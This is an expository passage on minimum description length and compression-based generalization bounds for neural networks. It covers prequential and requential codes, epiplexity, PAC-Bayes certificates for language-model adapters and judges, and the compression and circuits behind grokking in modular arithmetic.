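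Every example serves as held-out data once, because the learner has to predict its label before training on it. Storing a label helps only if the same input comes up again. Code length can therefore distinguish learners that a final test can't. After 100,000 random draws from the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a lookup table is almost perfect. But its code uses about 7.4 bits for the first appearance of nearly every pair, if its predictions for new pairs match how common each sum is, or about 74,000 bits in total. A learner that discovers addition after 500 examples needs about 3,700 bits, plus a little for the remaining uncertainty.

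### Codes for the labels of images

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared prequential codes with *variational codes*, which had been the traditional choice for neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classifies the variational code as a two-part code. The variational code describes a probability distribution over the weights instead of their exact values. Its length is the KL divergence of that distribution from a prior, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels.

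The comparison used 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10), each in ten classes. The lengths are in thousands of bits and include the cost of the model:

| Code | Digits: length | Digits: test accuracy | Photographs: length | Photographs: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

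On the digits, the prequential code took 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 without a model. Ordinary methods of compressing the weights did much worse. They needed over 400,000 bits for the digit network and 14 million for the photograph network just to encode the weights, before sending any labels.

Blier and Ollivier picked the best network for each code, and the variational code favoured smaller networks, so the table compares combinations of network and code. They could not explain why variational codes did so badly. The optimisation may have been imperfect, or the permitted distributions may have been too simple. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proved that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for Transformer encoders, a common type of network, so variational codes may not perform badly in general.

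A network can fit random labels perfectly with ordinary training, so low training error doesn't show that it has learned any structure. As a check, Blier and Ollivier used variational training on digits with random labels. The code length settled at the length needed to encode the labels without a model, and the weights contained no information about them. With the true labels, about half the code length was information in the weights.

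The prequential code is inefficient at the start of training, because a large network overfits its first few examples and may predict worse than chance. With one network trained on photographs, the code used fewer bits per new label than the no-model code after 1,000 examples, but its total length became shorter only after 5,000. Switching between models during the transmission reduces the number of extra bits used early on.

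### Separating structure from noise

A prequential code also pays for noise that no learner could predict. To estimate what the learner has learned, researchers subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same data:

learned structure ≈ Σ [log₂(1/p_i) − log₂(1/p_final)],

where p_i is the probability that example i's label received when its turn came, and p_final is the probability that the final model gives it. This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

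In the example with 1,000 labels, the second learner's estimate is about 50 bits. If noise reverses 10 per cent of the labels, each label carries only 0.53 bits of information about the rule, so the learner might need 94 examples instead of 50. Encoding those labels takes 94 bits, and each of the other 906 takes 0.469 bits, for a total of 519. Encoding all 1,000 labels with the final model would take 469 bits, so the estimate of learned structure, which is the difference between the two totals, is again 50 bits.

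For the learner that only stores, the amount of structure we measure depends on which data we use for the final loss. Its table gives the stored labels probability 1, so if we use the training data, all 1,000 bits of stored labels count as "structure". On new inputs the table still needs one bit per label, so the difference is zero. To estimate structure that generalizes, we need the final loss on held-out data.

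*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines structure without reference to a training run. The definition fixes a time limit and considers all programs that can generate data and calculate its probability within that limit. The best program minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Its length is the data's *epiplexity*, and the expected number of bits is the *time-bounded entropy*.

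The time limit matters because some patterns take too much computation to find, like the rule behind the pseudo-random labels in Feldman's example. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but under the new definitions it has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues also tested cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells, each updated by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had high entropy but no measurable structure. With rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short to write down, so epiplexity does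 not measure the length of the rule that produced the data.

In another experiment with rule 54, a network that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly became the better choice once it had enough computing power, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The network had probably learned to simulate the rule directly. Networks with less computing power had to rely on a larger collection of approximate patterns. So the best model for a learner with limited computing power can be much longer than the process it predicts.

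High epiplexity does not prove that there is a general rule either. If the data repeat arbitrary facts often enough, the best program will store them, which makes it longer. In Feldman's long-tailed tasks with random labels, the labels of the common items would count as structure by this measure.

The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of epiplexity. Both code lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible ones, so their difference can be too high or too low. The argument for subtracting also relies on *symmetry of information*, a property of Kolmogorov complexity by which describing two things together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first. Goldberg and colleagues note that this property generally fails under a time limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the subtraction also produces no message from which a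 receiver could rebuild the final model, and they construct a code that does. Finzi and colleagues found that the subtraction typically gave several times as many bits as that code, although the two ranked data sets similarly.

### The learner and the order of the data

The length of a prequential code depends on what the learner starts with. A learner with Program A built in needs almost no bits to encode parity labels, and neither does one with the complete parity table built in. A short code therefore rules out a table that the learner filled from these data, but not one that was built in. For the same reason, we can't calculate the code length from the finished predictor alone. Blier and Ollivier found that changing the training procedure altered the length even when the network design was fixed.

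The code's length also depends on the order of the examples. Suppose a learner finds the rule as soon as it has seen ten strings with fewer than five ones. If those strings come first among 1,000, the code is about ten bits long, but if they come last, it is 1,000 bits long. Averaging the length over several random orders reduces this problem.

The order of information within each example can also change the result. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. Models trained on that order were later more accurate at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better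 performance on any particular new task.

Although these lengths depend on the learner, they can help predict what it will do. Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. In some experiments, the digit's colour was an easy clue but less reliable than its shape. In others, the images carried watermarks that were more informative than the digit's shape, but only to a network that had memorized many separate patterns. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's code length and calculated how much data would make switching to another feature worthwhile. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

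The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. If the images also had watermarks, the networks switched from shape to memorized watermark patterns as the data grew further. Each pattern occurred in many images, so memorizing it eventually saved more bits than were needed to store it. The shortest total description can therefore contain a lookup table, even when there is a simpler rule based on the digit's shape.

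### Measuring the trained weights

A different measure starts from the trained network. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) combined MDL with *singular learning theory*, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Their two-part code gives a solution a short description if a large share of all weight settings makes almost the same predictions as that solution, much like the flat-region argument for PAC-Bayes bounds.

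Let ε be the permitted difference in predictions. As ε shrinks, the share of settings within that tolerance shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. With n examples, a tolerance of about 1/n is precise enough, so describing the solution takes about

λ log₂ n

bits, plus smaller terms. If every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, λ is half the number of parameters. With two such parameters and 10,000 examples, the formula gives 13.3 bits. If one of them has no effect, λ falls to 1/2 and the cost to 6.6 bits. Neural networks have many redundant combinations of weights, so λ can be far below half their number. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly, and it describes what happens as n grows without limit.

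For a trained network, researchers estimate a local version of λ by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues did this at several points in training for the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

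These fits left out the points outside the linear range. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, so part of the agreement may reflect that shared trend. Another compression method, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, showed a looser relationship. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the procedure's settings and may differ systematically from the true coefficients, which nobody knows for networks of this size.

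The direction of the trend matters for premise 2, which goes from low true error to a short description. Language models normally predict text better as training goes on, yet the Pythia models generally became harder to compress. Lower error can therefore come with a longer description when there is more to learn from the data. The opposite can happen when the task has a compact rule. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking* that an estimate of the weights' complexity fell sharply as networks learning modular arithmetic began to generalize.

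## Compression bounds for trained networks

The length of a trained network's code can be used in an Occam bound, but for most networks the resulting bound is vacuous. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images, the square-root form of the bound adds about 1,490 percentage points to the training error. With one bit per weight, it would still add 263 points. To keep the penalty to ten points, the code can be at most about 1,440 bits long, or one bit for every 700 weights.

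### Counting the bits of a network

Rounding the weights can't achieve this, so researchers limit what training may change. A typical calculation has five steps:

1. Before looking at the data, fix the network's design, its starting weights and the program that will decode it.
2. Train only a few numbers. In *subspace training*, every weight equals its starting value plus a fixed random mixture of a few hundred trainable numbers. A short seed regenerates the mixtures, so they add almost nothing to the description.
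3. Round the trained numbers to a few levels (*quantization*) and encode them. The count must include everything else the decoder needs, such as the spacing of the levels and any settings that depend on the data. Recording one choice out of eight takes three bits.
4. Decode the network and measure the training error of the decoded version.
5. Put the code length and that error into an Occam or PAC-Bayes bound.

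If 480 numbers take three bits each, the code is 1,440 bits long. With a training error of 2 per cent and δ = 0.05, the square-root form limits the true error to 12 per cent and the relative-entropy form to 6.2 per cent.

According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), Dziugaite and Roy (2017) were the first to get non-vacuous bounds in realistic settings with far more parameters than examples. Their PAC-Bayes bounds, for networks trained on handwritten digits, used a distribution over weights instead of a code. Zhou and colleagues (2018) based their bound on the length of a compressed network and extended the method to ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) combined subspace training with quantization. In 2024 they moved to language models by adding *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains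 a small correction to each, built from two thin matrices.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) applied the 2024 method to image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a code of about 40 bytes gave an error bound of 2.45 per cent, compared with a test error of 0.89 per cent. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the bound was 20.2 per cent and the test error was 15.0 per cent. However, the networks were first trained on a fifth of the digits and half of the photographs, and the code describes only the changes made by later training. On the photographs, the best bounds came when this later training improved the network only slightly or not at all. Like other bounds whose prior comes from part of the data, these are close to an ordinary held-out test and provide little evidence that the network is compact.

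### A bound for each token

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are not independent draws, because each depends on those before it. The bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, allows for this dependence. It limits the average loss per token, where the loss is ln(1/p) if the model gave the correct token probability p. In the form that Qiu and colleagues use,

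expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. C is essentially the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The bound applies to a smoothed model, which mixes a little uniform guessing into each prediction so that no single token can have an unlimited loss.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied *compute-optimal* models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each, which makes C about 0.139. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, C ln V is then 1.50 nats, and the √2 term adds another 0.53. The variance term adds more, but the bound can still be useful because uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

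C stays the same for larger models if bits per parameter and training tokens per parameter are both constant. The improvement with scale happened because the loss varied less from token to token in larger models, and rounding the weights did less damage.

The "expected loss" in the theorem is an average, over the contexts in the training text, of the loss we should expect if each context's next token were drawn again. Applying the theorem to new documents also requires assuming that their contexts resemble those in the training text. Qiu and colleagues apply it this way when they describe it as a bound for test data.

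### Coding only what the teacher changes

A 4-bit code has the same length however much information the weights contain. A prequential code avoids this problem but has to encode all the noise in the training data. *Requential coding*, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids both problems by describing a network trained on text that it generated itself.

The method uses two models. The *student* is the network to be described. The *teacher* learns from real data and usually has the same design. A sender has both models, while a receiver has only a copy of the untrained student. They repeat four steps:

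1. Sender and receiver use the student and a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text.
2. The sender compares the probabilities that the two models give the candidates, and selects one by a rule that makes it a random draw from the *teacher's* distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
4. Both train their copies of the student on it.

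At the end, the receiver has the trained student, although nobody has sent any weights, any real data or the teacher.

To see how selection works, suppose the student gives labels 0 and 1 equal probability, while the teacher gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The sender goes down the list, accepting every 1 and one in nine of the 0s. Nine out of ten accepted labels are then 1s, as the teacher requires, and finding one takes 1.8 candidates on average. With a more efficient rule, the average message takes at most

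KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, in bits. For one label, this divergence is 0.53 bits. A batch of 1,000 such labels has a divergence of 531 bits and an average message of at most 554, so the extra terms hardly matter for large batches.

If the labels are pure noise and the teacher has learned nothing about them, both models give each label probability 1/2. The divergence is then zero, whereas a prequential code would use one bit per label. The code therefore grows only when the teacher has learned something that the student hasn't. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also reset the teacher to the student's state from time to time, then retrained it on real data until it regained its earlier loss. They paused the student's training during this retraining,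 so the retraining added no bits to the code.

Sending a real message would be infeasible because it would require searching roughly 2^KL candidates, or 2^531 in the example. But a bound needs only a proof that the code exists, so Qiu and colleagues draw batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimated that random variation in the code's length was below 1 per cent of the total.

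### Shorter codes for larger models

In the compute-optimal language models, the requential code used about one bit per parameter. For models with about 100 million parameters, it used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than a prequential code. The prequential code used more bits than the raw 32-bit weights.

Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, across a hundredfold range of parameter counts. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks had the same effect. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the saving to the extra computation, since decoding a large student means running and training it. They think smaller models might compress further if more computation went into coding them.

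The bounds improved with scale as well. For models trained on two billion characters of English text, one character at a time, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. When the training text grew with the model, at 20 characters per parameter, the certified gap between training and expected loss was 0.26 nats for the largest model. The formula implies that a gap this small requires a code of at most about half a bit per parameter.

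The number of bits per parameter fell as a power law across the five largest models. If that continued indefinitely, the certified gap would shrink to zero, but this is an extrapolation from models with at most about a billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the code-length penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound predicted gradual overfitting. A code based only on the final weights could not have detected this accumulation of information. But the requential code can only grow, and it still includes information that the student has since lost, so it may overstate how much a model retains after many passes.

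### What a billion bits can hold

A model with a billion parameters, encoded at one bit per parameter, takes up a billion bits. Storing one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits, so a lookup table of the same size could hold 64 million tokens verbatim. That is 0.3 per cent of the 20 billion tokens used to train a compute-optimal model of this size. If the text were compressed to 5 bits per token, the table could hold 1 per cent.

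A code of this length therefore rules out a student that has stored most of its training text. It could still hold millions of separate facts, which Feldman's results suggest a good predictor may need. It could also hold a table of 21 million rows, each listing two tokens and the token most likely to follow them. Such a table would often be right on new text because common phrases recur, so a student could have a favourable bound and do well on a held-out test without having learned any compact rule.

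The bound limits how much information the student contains but does not show how the student uses it. A billion bits could describe a large program, a large table or a mixture of the two.

### Certificates that start from a trained model

Codes can be much shorter if sender and receiver already share a trained model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks each answer, such as by running tests on code, and rewards the correct ones. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with a large adapter (a trainable addition to the frozen model). A student with a tiny adapter then learned from the teacher, and they rounded the student adapter's numbers to five values.

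The bound penalizes only the complexity of the student's adapter, so the teacher can be as complex as necessary. The model's answers are random, and the usual proof doesn't cover random answers, so Zhu and colleagues treated each answer as a fixed function of the question and of random noise that doesn't depend on the adapter. If the adapter's code is 5,000 bits long, their formula subtracts about 7 percentage points from the accuracy measured on 456,285 mathematics problems.

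The guarantees covered accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new problems of the same kind. The guarantees apply to the student, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance. The code does not describe the four billion parameters that do most of the computation.

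The codes are even shorter in Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. A judge here is a language model that classifies another model's responses as safe or unsafe. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest adapter has a single trainable number in each of 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, and one shared 16-bit scale brings the total to 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer had its own scale.

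For an 80-bit adapter with a training error of 10 per cent, Lamb and colleagues' formula gives an error bound of about 27 per cent with 792 examples and 10.7 per cent with 300,567. On a data set of that size, they certified error rates between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent for five judges. Ordinary LoRA adapters had vacuous bounds in every case, although their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower.

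An 80-bit code can't store arbitrary labels for even 81 examples, so the adapter can't be a table of its 792 training examples. But the base model could contain a table of any size, and the bound would be the same.

The same is true when the "code" is a written instruction. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that make a language model detect hate speech, and measured each prompt's length by how improbable it was under another model. Their best bound on the error was 46.8 per cent, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2 per cent. Those four words only select a method for recognising hate speech that the model already had.

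Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this dependence on shared knowledge with the text of *Hamlet*. We can give someone the full text, a compressed file or a command that downloads it. If they have memorized the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, a code for an adapter is short only for someone who already has the base model.

The shared model must also be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. If its developers trained it on some of those examples, the bound could be too optimistic, for the same reason that a score on a contaminated test is.

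### Certifying the original network

Most of these bounds cover a compressed or distilled network rather than the one people want to use. A requential code describes the student, for example, and provides no code for the teacher. Bazinet and colleagues extend the guarantee to an unmodified network by comparing it with a simpler *surrogate*. If the original network is wrong on some input, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

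true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

An ordinary compression bound limits the first term. We can estimate the second using only fresh, unlabeled inputs, because we can see whether two networks disagree without knowing which is right.

On the digits, the original network had a test error of 0.50 per cent, and the bound certified an error of at most 3.45 per cent. On the photographs, the test error was 5.8 per cent and the certified limit was 35.1 per cent. Two earlier kinds of bound that also cover the unmodified network were much looser. One gave about 87 per cent on the digits and 91 per cent on the photographs, compared with an error of 90 per cent for random guessing. The other gave more than 300 million per cent on the digits.

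The best bounds, 1.8 per cent for the digits and 17.4 per cent for the photographs, came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the examples and tested on the rest. Those bounds don't use compression, so they don't measure how compact either network is.

A network that has a compressed surrogate may not be compact itself. Suppose the original predictor is Program A with a list of 10,000 exceptions. The list takes more than 200,000 bits, but the predictor disagrees with Program A alone on less than 1 per cent of strings. Adding about one percentage point to an error bound for Program A therefore gives a bound for the original. The surrogate shows that a short program can reproduce nearly all of the original's answers, but the original may compute them differently.

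The comparison can also be useful when neither network has a good bound. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models to 4 bits and certified that each disagreed with its original on at most about 2 per cent of inputs. Both models were still too large for a non-vacuous compression bound, but the bound on disagreement is enough to check that a smaller copy is a safe replacement.

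### Why no bound is tight in every case

A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error. Gastpar and colleagues proved that many kinds of bound can't be tight for every learning algorithm and every task when there is too little data. They call a setting *overparameterized* if no algorithm can reliably learn a task picked at random from a given collection. Any class of rules whose VC dimension is much larger than the number of examples, as is typical of large networks, meets this definition.

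Their first result concerns bounds that depend only on the training examples, the chosen predictor and the class it comes from. Suppose we have 10,000 labelled 20-bit strings and a complete table of 1,048,576 labels that agrees with all of them. The table's error is zero if it is the true rule, but about 49.5 per cent if a learner filled in the missing labels by flipping coins. When all labellings are equally likely to be true, both cases produce the same combinations of sample and table. A formula that uses only the sample and the table must therefore give the same answer for both, and will be wrong by about 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

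In general, with a class of VC dimension d and at most d/2 examples, any such estimate is off by roughly 12.5 percentage points or more on about half of the algorithm and task combinations in one of these two cases. A valid upper bound can't fall below the true error, so it has to be loose for some accurate predictors.

A bound may also take the learning algorithm into account, as the calculation of a requential code does. Gastpar and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case and illustrated it with parity rules. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns the wrong one has an error of 50 per cent. When there are fewer examples than input bits, several rules may fit the examples. If a learner favours some of these rules and learns them well, then for any way of estimating its error, there is a parity rule for which the estimate is off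 by at least 25 percentage points on more than 14 per cent of samples.

The two theorems imply that a bound can be tight throughout an overparameterized setting only if it comes with assumptions about the task or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that Dziugaite and Roy's result relied on one such assumption, that ordinary training on the digits finds a flat solution near the starting weights. Neither theorem applies to held-out data or shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network.

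They acknowledge that this interpretation is disputed. One objection is that a bound can be useful without being tight everywhere, because anyone can compute it for a given network and compare it with the error on held-out data. By that comparison, the 3.45 per cent bound for the digit network is fairly tight, while the 35.1 per cent bound for the photograph network is about six times its test error.

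## Description length when a network stops memorizing

Some small networks first fit their training examples with something like a lookup table and learn a general rule much later. Researchers can measure such a network's description length before and after the change, and in a few cases they also know how the network computes the rule.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets*. Most of their tasks used arithmetic modulo 97, in which only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so that 60 + 50 = 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division from half of all possible pairs. It got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out pairs, it made little progress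 until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. They called this late improvement *grokking*.

The delay between memorizing and generalizing is longest when the data are barely sufficient. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the pairs, removing one percentage point lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalize in the time allowed even with 95 per cent of the pairs, although the rule can be written in a few symbols.

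### Compressing a network as it trains

DeMoss and colleagues tracked the description length of transformers through this process. Their tasks were the four arithmetic operations modulo 113, each with 113², or 12,769, pairs of inputs. One-layer networks learned addition and multiplication from 20 per cent of the pairs, and two-layer networks learned subtraction and division from 30 per cent.

Compressing the weights directly reveals almost nothing, because most of their digits are random leftovers from the starting values and the training procedure. With the ordinary file compressor bzip2, the file size hardly changed during training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified the weights first:

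1. Replace each weight matrix with a *low-rank approximation*, which keeps only its strongest patterns and takes fewer numbers to write down.
2. Round those numbers to multiples of a chosen step.
3. Reject the result if it changes the network's loss by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress what remains with bzip2.

A search program tries many settings for the first two steps and keeps the smallest file that passes. The main runs had a tolerance of 1 nat (1.44 bits) per label. For the 2,554 training pairs in the addition task, the simplified network may therefore need up to 3,700 more bits to encode the labels, in exchange for a shorter description of the network.

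Complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized, across a range of tolerances. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their complexity rose and stayed high. The method needs both kinds of simplification, because rounding alone gave files about twice as long and did not show the rise and fall in networks that learned addition and subtraction with ordinary *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

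The clearest results came from networks trained with an extra penalty on the rank of their weight matrices. Since the compressor also exploits low rank, the penalty may have caused part of the fall in description length. Zhang and colleagues found that a complexity estimate that doesn't depend on rank in this way also fell sharply when their network generalized. They sorted the weights of a 48-layer transformer into four groups by size, cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, and scored each distinct block by how rarely small random programs produce it. Shrinking all the weights in proportion would not change this score. After the network had generalized, bypassing the attention heads in the middle third of the layers barely changed accuracy.

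### Longer than the table it replaces

An answer modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, so a table of the training answers takes about 17,400 bits when the training set is 20 per cent of the pairs. For a network with no training errors, the square-root form of the Occam bound is informative, meaning below 100 per cent, only if the network's code is shorter than about 7,400 bits, which is less than half the length of the table. With 30 per cent of the pairs, the threshold is about 11,000 bits.

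The bound is vacuous for every network that DeMoss and colleagues studied, even those that had learned the rule perfectly, because none got below the threshold. A one-layer network of this design has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than with naive methods. If that ratio applies to the finished networks, a rough estimate of their compressed size is 200,000 bits, more than the 87,100 bits needed for a table of all 12,769 answers.

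The measured description length fell when the networks generalized, but we can't use it to rule out a lookup table here. If a program for modular addition takes 500 bits, the bound on its error is 26 per cent, but the compressor did not find such a program in the weights.

In this case, held-out accuracy is much better evidence that the regularized networks are not lookup tables. Even if a table of the training pairs also used a + b = b + a, it would contain the reversed pair for only about a fifth of the held-out pairs. With guesses on the rest, it would score about 21 per cent, while the regularized networks reached 100 per cent.

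### The circuit that adds

The mechanism is known for modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the pairs. These networks treat numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then works in three steps:

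1. The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and adds these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

A full turn of the circle changes nothing, so the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. With k = 1, however, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a very narrow margin. The main network in the study used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

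Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, its loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the last layer, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats for uniform guessing. Four other training runs produced the same algorithm with different frequencies.

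There are 56 distinct frequencies, so naming the five takes 22 bits. Someone who understands the circuit could therefore describe nearly everything the network does in far fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor needs.

Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to look for the circuit earlier in training. They measured how well the network performed with only those frequencies, and how well it performed on its training data without them. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 steps. The circuit then grew until about step 9,400, while held-out loss hardly changed. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the next 4,600 steps, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. For several thousand steps, the network contained both a growing general circuit and much of a memorized table. A network with a long description can therefore still contain a compact mechanism.

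*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Being able to reconstruct the change afterwards doesn't mean they could have predicted it.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A network that already fits its training data can still lower its loss by giving the right answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this trade-off favours the more *efficient* circuit, the one that produces higher scores from weights of a given overall size. A memorizing circuit must store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow. A general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its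 efficiency stays the same. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

The two circuits should then be equally efficient at some critical number of examples. This number resembles the 544 labels that Program A needed before it shortened a message, although efficiency here is measured by the size of the weights instead of the number of bits.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and found that larger data sets required larger weights to produce the same scores. In networks that used only the general circuit, the size of the data set made no difference. They also trained networks on every pair until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset's size was below a sharp threshold, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to almost zero. As predicted, the threshold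 didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six generalized only partially, including one that was right on 83 per cent of the test pairs.

Varma and colleagues consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because the original million-step run used none. They suspect that ordinary training has a weaker effect in the same direction as weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites further reports of grokking without weight decay, including some in which the weights grew as the network generalized.

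The type of network seems to affect how much grokking depends on weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simple networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations and found a sharp boundary, near a weight decay of 1.0, between those that grokked and those that didn't. By contrast, in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) found that networks with a single hidden layer generalized after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with a moderate amount.

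### Does compression cause generalization?

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. If so, forcing a network to be simple from the start should speed up generalization. Mehendale and Chopra tested this for *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. They capped the rank of one matrix in a transformer at 16, 24 or 32, all above the 13 directions the finished solution needs. None of these caps made the network generalize sooner on average. Caps on another matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all.

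The timing is also evidence against falling rank as the cause of grokking. In 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97, held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, whether it did so early or late. Rank fell by about 60 per cent in these networks after the early effects of weight decay had passed, but by only 15 to 23 per cent in networks that memorized without generalizing. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Rank is only one part of description length, so other kinds of simplification could still play a causal role.

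This order makes sense if the general circuit has to form alongside the memorized answers before weight decay can remove them. The network can't become much simpler until that removal is under way, and it may keep getting simpler for a long time. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the matrix representing the input symbols kept losing rank for tens of thousands of steps after generalization. In simple networks, the rank measured at the moment of generalization was three to five times the final rank.

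Other measures of complexity begin to fall earlier. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimated how many separate linear rules a network uses by moving in a straight line from one input to another and checking whether the output also changed in a straight line. If the inputs form ten equal groups, and the output changes in a straight line within each group but not between groups, the measure is ten. In three small tasks, the measure fell steadily between memorization and generalization, almost in proportion to the loss on held-out data. The overall size of the weights tracked that loss much less regularly.

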